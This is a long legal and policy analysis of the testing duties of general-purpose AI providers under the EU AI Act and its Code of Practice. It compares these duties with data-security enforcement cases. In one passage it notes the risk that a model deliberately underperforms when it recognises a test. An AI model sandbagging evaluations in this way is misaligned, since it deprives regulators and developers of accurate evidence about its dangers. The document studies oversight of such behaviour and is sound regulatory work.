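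Published estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act are less useful. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) both cite figures of up to €400,000, or 17% of development costs. The 17% comes from a 2021 study, written when the draft Act had no rules for general-purpose models. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards, but that estimate is for a high-risk system.

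An older estimate, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), does cover general-purpose models. It used a stricter draft of the rules and assumed five extra staff working on internal evaluation for at least three months. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, it put the total cost of compliance at 0.42% of investment, or about €1 million, including roughly €138,000 for external evaluation. That is less than a tenth of the cost of a trial like Active Site's. The estimate may be about right for a provider that relies on automated tests but much too low for one that has to run trials with people.

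### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented, though the trial resembles Active Site's. A provider has finished a new model, and its automated tests suggest the model would not help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. A trial with novices would give better evidence, but it would cost €2 million and delay the release by eight weeks. Each week of delay would cost €6 million in lost profit, so the total burden is €50 million. The provider estimates the loss from a serious outbreak at €200 billion.

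The provider estimates the probability from three guesses. There is 1 chance in 20 that the automated tests have missed a real danger. If they have, there are 4 chances in 5 that the trial would reveal it and lead the provider to strengthen its safeguards. And without stronger safeguards, there is 1 chance in 400 that someone would use the model to cause an outbreak. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000, so the trial would avoid an expected loss of €20 million.

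Under the Hand formula, the provider may skip the trial because its €50 million burden exceeds the €20 million expected loss. Under the British test with a factor of 10, the provider must run the trial because the burden is below the €200 million limit. With a factor of 2, the limit falls to €40 million and the provider may skip the trial. The table shows how these results change with the estimated probability.

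| Reduction in the probability of an outbreak | Expected loss avoided | Hand formula | Gross disproportion, factor 2 | Gross disproportion, factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | €2 million | Skip | Skip | Skip |
| 1 in 10,000 | €20 million | Skip | Skip | Run the trial |
| 1 in 1,000 | €200 million | Run the trial | Run the trial | Run the trial |

A tenfold increase in the probability reverses the answer under the Hand formula but not the answer with a factor of 10. A tenfold decrease reverses only the answer with a factor of 10. Choosing the factor is also hard, because a tiny chance of an enormous loss is not obviously a "high" or a "low" risk. HSE expects employers to consider the severity of a major accident as well as the risk to each individual, which points towards the higher factor.

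The other ideas of proportionality give different results. If a developer's means counted, a start-up that could not survive the delay might skip the trial while a large company with the same model had to run it, although the outbreak would be just as bad. If effort has to match risk, the trial's price is irrelevant, and the possibility of a biological catastrophe, together with real doubt about the automated tests, makes a strong case for running it. If the AI Office ordered the trial, the provider's best argument would be that a less burdensome method could answer the question equally well.

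Most of the burden in the example comes from the delay. If the provider ran the trial after release, it would pay only €2 million, and the Hand formula would require the trial even if the later result prevented only half as much harm. METR similarly proposes in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, with faster tests on each new model in between. Several companies could share the cost, and adding another model to an existing trial is cheap. But the proposal depends on being able to tighten safeguards after release, which is impossible once a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) have been available for anyone to download.

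### When nobody knows the probability

The obvious objection to this arithmetic is that the important numbers are guesses. A harbour has records of how often barges break loose, but there is no such record for outbreaks caused with the help of an AI model, so 1 in 400 could as easily be 1 in 40 or 1 in 40,000. The loss is also uncertain, since a pandemic could cost trillions. Even the part researchers can study is hard to predict. Active Site's result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had made predictions about it. A provider that wants to avoid a trial can choose a low number, a regulator that wants one can choose a high number, and neither can show the other is wrong.

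One reply relies on the precautionary principle, which in EU law allows authorities to act against a serious risk before scientists have established its full extent. It does not cover purely hypothetical risks, and the measures must still be proportionate. The preamble to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* invokes the principle particularly for systemic risks that cannot be fully assessed from the available data. The principle is an answer to a provider that says it need not test because nobody has proved any danger. It fits testing especially well, since a test can supply some of the missing data. But it does not determine how much testing a provider must do, because a weekend of testing and a six-week trial are both precautions.

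The disproportion factor is another reply, because it builds in a margin for error on the side of safety. But it is customarily no larger than 10, and the guesses in the example could be wrong by more than a factor of 10. The burden of proof may help more, because under *Edwards* the mine owner has to show the gross disproportion and loses without credible figures. HSE also expects employers to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, especially when they use the calculation to justify doing less. A provider whose answer changes as easily as the one in the table would have a hard time persuading a British inspector. The provider would be better placed if the Commission wanted to fine it under the AI Act, since the Commission would normally have to prove the breach.

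A more practical reply is to compare tests with one another, which does not require putting a value on a catastrophe. Suppose a provider has €2 million for biological testing and must choose between a method that finds a hidden ability four times in five and one that finds it twice in five. Both detection rates are multiplied by the same probability and the same loss, so the first method is better however much harm an outbreak would do. A regulator could use this reasoning against a provider that saved €50,000 by giving its model one attempt at each task when ten attempts would have revealed much more.

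Comparing a developer's spending on different risks cannot determine how large its budget should be, but it can show when a budget is odd. A company that spends ten times as much on preventing its model from embarrassing it as on biological testing could hardly claim that it cannot afford a biology trial. This comparison is probably the most useful reply to such claims for now, because it requires evidence only about how well tests work, which researchers can gather.

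HSE mostly avoids the problem because its inspectors first ask whether an employer has followed established good practice. They turn to cost-benefit analysis mainly where good practice is missing, outdated or a poor fit. Even then, an employer cannot rely on the analysis alone or use it to undermine existing standards. AI testing has little established good practice, so a regulator would have to rely mostly on cost-benefit analysis in the cases where its figures are least reliable.

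### Whether cost can limit Article 55

Providers can cite C-127/05 as a partial answer to the argument that legislators deliberately left cost out of Article 55(1)(a). During negotiations on the 1989 directive, the United Kingdom and Ireland asked for a "reasonably practicable" clause and did not get it. The European Court of Justice still refused to infer that employers were liable without fault. An omission is therefore weak evidence that legislators wanted the strictest possible duty. But the court did not hold that employers could weigh cost under the directive, so the case does not establish that providers can do so under Article 55.

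Article 56(2)(d) of the Act requires the measures in codes of practice to be proportionate to the risks, and the Code accordingly ties the degree of scrutiny to the systemic risks at each stage of a model's life. Its signatories accept that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. They may use a more efficient method if they can show that it makes the model at least as safe. They can also skip some evaluation work for a model that is similar to, and no more capable than, one already found safe. None of these allowances depends on what a test costs, and signatories also undertake to give their evaluation teams adequate staff and computing budgets.

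On this reading, a provider can choose the cheaper of two equally informative tests, and it can stop when further testing would add almost nothing. It probably can't omit the only good test for a grave risk because of its cost, especially when that cost is a small fraction of what the provider spent on training. The invented example is harder because the trial itself is affordable, but the delay is expensive and the risk is very uncertain. Other EU laws, such as the GDPR, mention cost explicitly, and pollution law lets authorities relax some emission limits where compliance would cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit. Article 55 doesn't mention cost, so a provider would have to rely on the general principle of proportionality and persuade a court that a less burdensome test would have been enough.

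The Code relaxes some duties for small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, but holds them to the same standard of evaluation. This makes sense because a developer's small size doesn't make its model less dangerous. These companies can send the AI Office less detailed reports on their models, and can put one board member in charge of overseeing systemic risk, where a larger company would need a committee or an independent body. They can also ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation and with monitoring after release.

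Few small firms are likely to need this relief. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the threshold of 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of euros, though the price has probably fallen since. A start-up with 40 staff, little revenue and €100 million from investors could still count as small, but a €2 million trial would take only 2% of its money. Staffing the trial would be harder. Active Site needed four people for more than a year, a tenth of the start-up's workforce, and METR considers a lack of skilled people a greater obstacle to such trials than money. Such a company could gain more from help in finding outside evaluators than from permission to write a shorter report.

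## How courts and regulators have enforced such duties in data security

Authorities have applied the terms "state of the art" and "costs of implementation" since Article 32 of the GDPR took effect in May 2018. They have no official list of adequate measures, because the article requires security "appropriate to the risk", and airlines, banks and tax offices hold different data on different systems. American authorities have faced the same difficulty under an even vaguer law. Data security enforcement is the closest precedent for what the AI Office will have to do under Article 55 of the AI Act.

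### How the UK regulator proved its case against British Airways

In June 2018 an attacker used the login of an employee at Swissport, a ground-handling company with remote access to some of British Airways' software. The login gave access to only a restricted part of the airline's network. The attacker broke out of it, found an administrator's password in an unencrypted file and eventually changed the code of the airline's website so that it sent customers' card details to BAways.com. The theft ended on 5 September, after a third party alerted the airline. By then the attacker may have accessed the data of about 430,000 people.

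The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), led the investigation for authorities across the EU, since the GDPR still applied in Britain. In its *Penalty Notice* (2020), the ICO first set out the legal standard. To avoid judging with hindsight, it asked which risks the airline knew of or could reasonably have foreseen, and which measures the airline could and should have had in place. The airline largely accepted this description of the law but argued that the ICO had misapplied it.

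The ICO then examined eight steps of the attack. For each, it looked for a failure, published guidance on the problem, and a measure that would have prevented the step or limited the damage. The table lists four of the steps.

| Step in the attack | Failure | Guidance already public | Measures available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry with a supplier's login | A single username and password was enough | US standards institute NIST, 2016: use multi-factor authentication whenever possible | Multi-factor authentication, a list of permitted internet addresses, or a more secure private connection |
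| Escape from the restricted area | Users could open software they did not need | Citrix (the remote-access supplier) and the security firm Mandiant, 2016: remove unneeded functions | Lists of permitted or forbidden programs |
| Discovery of an administrator's password | The airline stored it in plain text | UK National Cyber Security Centre, February 2018: do not store passwords in plain text | Tools in the airline's existing Microsoft software |
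| Change to the website's code | Nothing alerted staff to unauthorised changes | Payment-card industry standard, May 2018: compare critical files at least weekly | Software that monitors files for changes |

The ICO had little difficulty assessing cost. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The ICO called it and its alternatives "readily available and mature solutions" that the airline could have introduced "without excessive cost". In its press release, the ICO added that none of the measures on its list involved excessive cost or technical barriers. Because the precautions were so cheap and so many customers' card details were at stake, the Hand formula and the British gross-disproportion test would lead to the same result. The airline did not have to adopt every measure on the list, since any one of the three ways of protecting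 the login would have been appropriate.

Some of the strongest evidence came from the airline's own files. Its October 2017 policy required multi-factor authentication for all remote access from outside the network, but 13 of the 243 applications on the remote-access system lacked it. The airline said it had made an exception after a risk assessment, but could not produce a copy of the assessment. The ICO concluded that it was impossible to tell whether the airline had considered the risk, the state of the art or the cost at all.

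The ICO also judged the airline's security testing, which makes the case more comparable to Article 55. The airline had used penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. The ICO thought the scope of these tests was inadequate and that more rigorous tests, or tests simulating an attacker already inside the network, would probably have revealed many of the problems. Code reviews had confirmed that the website's code worked, but they missed a feature that recorded card details and had been left on by mistake since 2015. The ICO did not need to decide how much testing would have been enough to reach these conclusions, because the attack had exposed what the testers overlooked.

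The airline argued that if it had blocked this way in, a skilled attacker might have found another. The ICO answered that it was penalising the airline for the poor security the attack had exposed, not for being attacked, and that the security would have been just as poor if the attacker had needed a different route. It also rejected the suggestion that airlines should face different security standards from other industries. The airline never admitted liability.

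### Why the fine fell from £183 million to £20 million

In July 2019 the ICO proposed a fine of £183.39 million, about 1.5% of the airline's worldwide turnover in 2017. It had set the amount using an unpublished draft procedure guided by turnover. The airline objected that turnover had no meaningful relationship to the wrong, and by December the ICO had agreed not to use the procedure. It still considered turnover as one factor among several, reasoning that a fine large enough to deter a small business would not deter a company with revenue of £12 billion.

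The ICO instead worked from the factors listed in the GDPR and in its own published policy, and arrived at £30 million. It cut this by 20%, to £24 million, because the airline had promptly informed customers and authorities, offered to reimburse losses and improved its security. It then took off another £4 million because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Most of the total fall of £163 million came earlier, after the airline had supplied new facts about the attack and challenged the method of calculation.

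The regulator kept its central finding of breach through two rounds of written argument but cut the fine to about a ninth of its original size. It had plenty of outside guidance on passwords but very little on how large a fine to set for failing to protect them.

The regulator brought a similar case against the outsourcing company Capita, from which hackers stole data on 6.6 million people in 2023. Capita's systems raised an alert within minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the infected device, against its own target of one hour. The regulator first proposed a fine of £45 million. In October 2025 it fined Capita £14 million under a settlement in which the company admitted liability and agreed not to appeal.

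### What a breach proves, and who must prove the rest

The leading judgment on Article 32 is the European Court of Justice's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). In July 2019 Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the computer system of the National Revenue Agency, the country's tax authority, and that personal data from it had appeared online. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One, identified as VB, claimed 1,000 leva (about €510) for her fear that someone might misuse her data or use it to blackmail, assault or kidnap her.

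An administrative court in Sofia dismissed the claim. It held that hackers had caused the breach, that VB had not proved any neglect by the agency, and that she had suffered no damage the law would compensate. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

They held that a breach alone does not prove that security was inadequate. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, and it "in no way purports to eliminate" the risk of a breach. It also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, which would make no sense if a single successful attack proved a violation before they could offer any evidence.

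A national court must therefore assess the measures themselves, in two stages. It first identifies the risks of a breach, with their likelihood and severity. It then asks whether the measures were appropriate to those risks, considering the state of the art, the cost and the kind of data processing involved. The organisation has some discretion in choosing its measures, but the court must examine what they contained, how the organisation applied them and what effect they had in practice, not just what the organisation intended. A comparable review of an AI developer would examine the tests it ran as well as its published testing policy.

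The Court of Justice sided with VB on the burden of proof, ruling that the organisation that controls the data must prove that its security was appropriate. The judges relied mainly on the wording of the GDPR, but they also gave practical reasons. Organisations have a stronger incentive to prevent breaches if they know they will have to justify their security, and the right to compensation would be much less effective if victims had to prove that the security was inadequate.

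A court may not need an expert's report on the security measures if, for example, an independent authority has recently reviewed them. If an expert does find the measures appropriate, the court must still make its own assessment. The tax agency could not escape liability merely because criminals had carried out the attack, but it could by proving that no failure of its own had caused VB's damage. The judges also held that fear of future misuse can itself be damage that the law compensates. They left the Bulgarian courts to decide whether the agency's security had been good enough.

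The burden of proof matters most where experts disagree about what is adequate. Suppose one credible expert testifies that the agency should have encrypted a database, another testifies that encryption was unnecessary, and the court cannot decide between them. Under C-340/21, the agency has failed to prove its case, so the court must treat its security as inadequate. If VB had the burden, the agency would win on the same evidence.

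The Court of Justice described this as a rule of general application, so an authority seeking to fine a company might also try to rely on it. But because a fine is a punishment, an authority would be unwise to base one only on the company's silence. In the British Airways case, three years earlier, the regulator had gathered evidence of each failure.

The burden-of-proof rule in C-340/21 may not carry over to the AI Act. The judges based it on GDPR provisions that require every organisation to be able to demonstrate compliance. Article 55 of the AI Act imposes a similar requirement only on providers that follow neither a code of practice nor a harmonised standard. The AI Office could cite the case to argue that those providers bear the burden of proof, but it would be harder to argue this against a provider that had signed the Code.

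### Fair notice and vague orders in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has brought data-security cases since 2005 under a ban on "unfair" business practices that Congress added to the agency's governing statute in 1938. The ban does not mention security or the state of the art. Most of the companies settled, so for a decade appeal courts rarely had to decide how much notice of what the ban required a company was entitled to before the FTC sued it.

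The hotel company Wyndham did not settle with the FTC. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the card details of more than 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the FTC, Wyndham stored card details in readable text and had no firewalls at critical points in its network. At least one hotel used "micros" as both the username and the password for a system made by Micros. Wyndham argued that the Constitution protected it from liability because it had no fair notice of which security practices the law required.

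In *FTC v Wyndham* (2015) the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this defence. By statute, a practice can be unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The judges read this as a cost-benefit test, much like the Hand formula. They accepted that some cases would be close, but said companies have no right to a law precise enough to settle every close case. A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful.

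The facts made this an easy case. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls or encryption in important places, not just weak ones. In 2007 the FTC had published a guide for businesses that advised against many of the same practices, and its earlier complaint against a payment processor, CardSystems, closely matched the allegations against Wyndham. The judges wondered whether it was fair to expect a company in 2008 to study such complaints, but Wyndham had not claimed to be unaware of them. After the second break-in, Wyndham also had little reason to think its security was beyond criticism.

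The case has limited value to regulators for two reasons. The lawsuit was at an early stage, so the judges had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, and they did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law. They also applied a lenient test of notice because Wyndham had insisted that the courts interpret the statute without deferring to the FTC. When a court does defer to an agency's interpretation, a company can demand much greater certainty about what that interpretation requires.

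The FTC did worse against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. In 2005 somebody installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, contrary to company policy. For months in 2007 and 2008, other users of its network could download a document containing personal details of 9,300 patients. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded it and offered to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to receive the file. The FTC eventually ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to establish and maintain a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

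The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 6 June 2018. Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) described the case as a closely watched challenge to the FTC's authority over data security. In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unlawfully poor, but still found the order unenforceable because it required the company to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" and did not forbid any particular act.

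To explain the problem, Tjoflat imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD's new programme lacked some measure, "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. Since the order does not mention x, the court has no basis for preferring either expert, and it cannot punish LabMD without clear and convincing evidence of a violation. If it ordered LabMD to adopt x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the court was managing the company's security. By contrast, an order to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs would have been easy to enforce.

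The two American rulings are compatible. A court can apply an open standard to past conduct when the failures are glaring, as they allegedly were at Wyndham. But an order governing future conduct has to tell the company what to do, and repeating the open standard adds nothing to the law the company already has to obey. The FTC loses the contest between the two experts because it has to prove the violation. Under the rule in C-340/21, the company would lose because it would bear the burden of proof.

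LabMD's case was decided under American rules about court orders and does not bind anyone in Europe, but the AI Office would face the same practical problem if it ordered a provider to "test to the state of the art". A provider would know how to comply with an order to repeat the hacking tests with professional tools, fine-tuning and at least ten attempts at each task, but officials would first need to know which tests they wanted before they could write one.

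### How far the comparison with AI testing holds

Security regulators usually begin investigating after a breach. British Airways had to report one, and the attacker's route showed the regulator where to look. Poor testing of an AI model leaves no such evidence. On the day of release, a model with an undetected hacking ability looks the same as one without it. Even if a criminal later uses the model, investigators may struggle to establish how much it helped, or whether better testing would have led the developer to add a safeguard.

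The nearest equivalent to a breach is a later test that reveals a dangerous ability the developer's own tests missed. If outside researchers run such a test, the AI Office can ask the developer about a specific method and result. The reasoning in C-340/21 fits this situation well. The discovery does not prove that the developer tested badly, since the method may not have existed at release, but it is a good reason to examine what the developer did.

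Testers can run a stronger test on the same AI model and measure what the extra effort would have revealed, as long as the developer has kept that version and gives them access. This is one advantage over evidence from a breach, since nobody could rerun the attack on British Airways to find out whether the hacker would have got in by another route.

Security measures are also more familiar than methods of AI testing. Multi-factor authentication does much the same job at an airline as at a bank, so a regulator can say with some confidence what it would have prevented, but nobody can say in advance what another week of red-teaming will find in a new model. Some testing practices are still basic enough to treat like familiar security measures, such as giving an agent the tools its task requires, allowing it more than one attempt, and checking whether a faulty test environment caused its failures.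 A developer that neglected these could not easily blame the novelty of the field, though it would have a better defense if accused of fine-tuning its model for one week when it should have done so for three.

The largest difference between data security and AI testing is the guidance available to regulators. Against British Airways, the ICO could cite government agencies, the payment-card industry, an association of software-security specialists and the company that supplied the remote-access system, all of which agreed on essentials such as giving users only the access their jobs require. The ICO accepted that some of this guidance did not impose "prescriptive requirements", but together it came close to a shared measure. This limits the value of data security as a precedent for AI. Regulators have enforced security duties without one official list, but they could rely on broad agreement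 among independent experts, which is much weaker in AI testing.

Enforcement based on a company's own policies is easier to apply to AI. If a developer promised to run a biology evaluation before every major release and then skipped one, the AI Office could use that promise as the UK regulator used the airline's policy on multi-factor authentication, without having to establish what other developers do. It could also ask why the developer had made an exception, and a developer without a written reason would be in the same position as an airline that had lost its risk assessment. However, this method favours companies that promise little, because a policy that requires only "appropriate testing" gives the authority almost nothing to cite.

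The security cases are also most convincing where a protection was missing altogether, like Wyndham's firewalls or the second login check on the airline's 13 applications. Similarly, if an AI provider released a highly capable model without testing its hacking ability at all, the AI Office could probably prove a breach of Article 55 without any shared measure. A provider that tested over a weekend, with one attempt at each task, would be much harder to pursue. The provider and the AI Office would call experts who disagreed about whether a weekend was reasonable, and the judges would have to choose between them, which Tjoflat thought no court could do.

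## What the EU Code of Practice fixes about testing before release

The Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets a minimum for elicitation, gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, and usually requires outside evaluators. A provider that had signed it could not easily defend testing a model's hacking ability over a single weekend with one attempt at each task. But the Code is much less clear about how much careful testing is enough, because it requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods without specifying the tests and defines much of the required effort only as "adequate" resources.

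### State of the art as a step above best practice

The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, and a provider may meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

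These definitions set a higher bar than most older laws. The Code treats what medical-device law calls the state of the art as only best practice. It also goes further than Germany's middle level, which does not require general acceptance, by requiring a state-of-the-art technique to be ahead of accepted practice. The higher bar avoids the problem in the tugboat case, where a whole trade could lag behind.

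Read literally, the definition places the state of the art beyond best practice, which can make it impossible to meet. If every provider fine-tunes its models for hacking tests and nobody knows a better technique, fine-tuning is best practice and no provider can go beyond it. But the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, so the sensible reading is that the best known method is enough.

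The Code applies its higher standard, "state of the art", to the tests that matter most before release. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", and Appendix 3 repeats the phrase for elicitation and for tests of a model's safeguards. For some other duties, such as monitoring a model after release, the developer's measures only have to be appropriate.

It is harder to establish where the forefront lies. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to locate it for the access that outside evaluators get. In their classification, best practice lets evaluators query a model before release, including a version without safety training, and read its reasoning. The state of the art also lets them fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind each output, because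 companies had given outsiders such access before. They placed full access to a model's internal workings beyond the state of the art because outside evaluators had not tried it on closed models.

This method is workable, but it defines the forefront as the furthest any company has gone, while the Code's definition also includes research. Charnock and colleagues themselves report that full access has been most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour in open models. A regulator could argue that such research already makes full access part of the state of the art. Appendix 3 also lists some internal data among the things evaluation teams should receive "as appropriate".

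The AI Office is still asking experts similar questions. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November 2026, invites them to a January 2027 workshop on the state of the art in embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents for an extended period. The Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, was also at an early stage. Its members spent part of 23 November discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

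### Fixed and open points on the scope of testing

The table sorts the Code's main testing provisions by the four questions of scope.

| Question | Fixed or nearly fixed | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks? | Four specified risks, plus a structured search for others | Which other risks are systemic, and how many scenarios to develop |
| Which methods? | Some open-ended testing; valid and reproducible results; outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Which "at least state-of-the-art" tests to run |
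| How much effort? | Elicitation that matches likely misusers and expected use; 20 business days as an example | "Adequate" access, staff and computing |
| When to stop? | A full assessment before market placement, and no release unless the provider finds the risk acceptable | The provider's own criteria for acceptable risk, and how sure it must be |

Every signatory must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation. This removes much of the freedom that Article 55 leaves, since a provider can no longer interpret "systemic risk" to exclude cyber-attacks, for example. Each signatory also lists other possible risks, drawing on examples such as risks to economic security and public mental health, and decides which of them are systemic, so two providers could still disagree about whether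 to test for emotional dependence on chatbots.

The Code is less specific about methods. Measure 3.2 lists question sets, benchmark tests, red-teaming and "human uplift studies" (trials like Active Site's, which measure how much a model helps people) as examples, without ranking them, so it leaves open whether a provider must run an expensive trial with novices. It does require some open-ended testing, to look for behaviour that no fixed set of tasks would reveal. Results must also be reproducible, accurate within the test, and a fair guide to behaviour outside it. The glossary suggests ways to show this, such as repeating tests under different conditions and keeping test questions out of the training data, but doesn't require any particular one.

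The Code requires signatories to use outside evaluators unless their model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, or they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. Cost and an approaching launch date are not exceptions. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that finds nobody must treat the lack of outside testing as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

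Evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, but the Code does not specify how much income from one client would compromise a testing company. The AI Office has begun to fill this gap. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, it presented proposed requirements to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July 2026, as part of its work on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Its October report on the workshop responds to their questions and concerns with the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops. Even so, the report makes more progress towards a shared measure of who may test than of how much testing they must do.

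Article 55 requires state-of-the-art "protocols" but does not make clear whether a protocol includes elicitation. The Code resolves this in Appendix 3, which requires signatories to use a state-of-the-art level of elicitation. At a minimum, they must get as much out of the model as likely misusers could, and give it the tools and software that its users are likely to connect to it. They must also reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms because it recognises a test.

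The Code requires providers to give evaluation teams enough time to design, run, debug and analyse their tests competently. It introduces the figure of 20 business days with "for example", although Charnock and colleagues treat it as a minimum requirement. A provider could reasonably spend five days repeating a familiar automated test. But if it gave all its evaluators only a week, as some outside testers received in 2025, it would have to explain why none of its tests were among the "most" for which 20 days is appropriate under the Code.

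The glossary does not define "adequate", but the Code gives purposes that help to interpret it. Computing budgets must allow long and repeated runs, and engineers must be able to find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. A budget that does not allow a test to be rerun after a suspicious result is therefore inadequate, whatever its size. Proportionality may also affect the interpretation. The European Commission's legal analysis, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), considers it when interpreting a neighbouring group of duties, including one on the staff, money and computing available for managing risk.

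Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must complete a full assessment and conclude that the risks are acceptable. A launch date is not a sufficient reason to stop testing. For each of the four specified risks, the signatory must define measurable levels of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for possible weaknesses in its tests, including poor elicitation. A signatory that tests less should therefore need a wider margin. But signatories set the levels themselves, and the Code doesn't specify how wide the margin must be.

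A signatory may have to revisit its assessment after release. If evaluation methods improve materially, it may have to update its Model Report, the document that explains the assessment to the AI Office. Even without such improvements, it must update the report for its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

The Model Report must describe how the provider ran and scored its tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and all results relevant to understanding the risks. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can expose a common fault but will often miss a rarer one. If a broken test environment spoiled one attempt in five, five samples would include a spoiled attempt about two times in three, but if it spoiled one in 20, the chance would be less than one in four. The AI Office can ask for more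 samples, which matters most when the first five look suspicious.

### Two ways to do less

Developers can do less under the exception for a risk that a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), who include AI Office staff writing in a personal capacity, describe a result that might qualify. They argue that a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed under real conditions, so a cheap test can sometimes rule out a higher risk.

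"Unlikely" is weaker than "conclusively", however, and a model can fail an easy task because its testers did a poor job of drawing out its abilities. A provider would need good evidence that the cheap test reliably catches dangerous models, which would probably have to come from more demanding tests of earlier models. The exception also appears only in a recital, which guides interpretation. Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations and does not repeat the exception. The exception may help with a model that is weak in a particular field, but a leading model is unlikely to fail a simple hacking test badly enough to benefit.

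The "similarly safe or safer" route suits a company releasing, say, a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model. The company compares the new model with a "safe reference model" for each risk. The company must not foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way, or know of any other difference likely to increase the risk materially. The new model must also score no higher on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. If the new model qualifies, the company can release it without outside evaluators. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly reports.

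Those benchmark tests must themselves be at least state of the art, so this route still requires someone to decide what good testing is. Suppose the old and new models both score 98% on an outdated hacking test. The new model could still be much more capable, because the test leaves almost no room for a higher score. A provider that relied on this result would need to show that the test could still distinguish between the two models.

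The reference model may also have had little testing. A model already on the market when the Code appeared can be a reference model without having gone through the Code's full assessment, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Long use without serious incidents is some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence for rare catastrophes than for everyday harms. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

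### Reasons the provider must be able to show

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment, and of why they chose any best practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method they rely on to show that they follow the Code. They do not have to collect these reasons in one document, but they must supply them if the AI Office asks.

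Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these choices as decisions. This is only partly true of providers that have signed the Code. A decision to stop testing a dangerous model almost certainly counts as a key decision, so the AI Office should be able to obtain the reasons for it under Measure 10.1. The Model Report must also justify the provider's conclusion that the risks are acceptable. But a provider need not volunteer its reasons for choosing each method, and the public may never see them.

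The duty gives the AI Office a version of the argument that worked against British Airways, which could not produce the risk assessment behind an exception to its own security policy. A signatory that cannot explain why it stopped after ten attempts is open to similar criticism, even if ten were enough. The duty is much less useful against a provider with a plausible written explanation, because the Code does not specify how good the reasons must be. The Code requires reasons for the method chosen but does not expressly require the provider to explain why it rejected a stronger one.

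### Two providers with the same hacking risk

Mougan and colleagues compare three published tests of a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The tests illustrate the choices that providers face. HonestCyberEval gives the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw, which makes the test cheap but unrealistic. A model's failure is therefore informative, but its success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts and covers more stages of an attack, but testers have to set up several systems. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive.

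In this example, with invented plans and figures, two signatories are preparing to release models of similar ability. Customers can use each model only through its developer's own servers.

| | Low spender | High spender |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | HonestCyberEval and BountyBench | The same, plus CyberGym |
| Attempts at each task | 10 | 100 |
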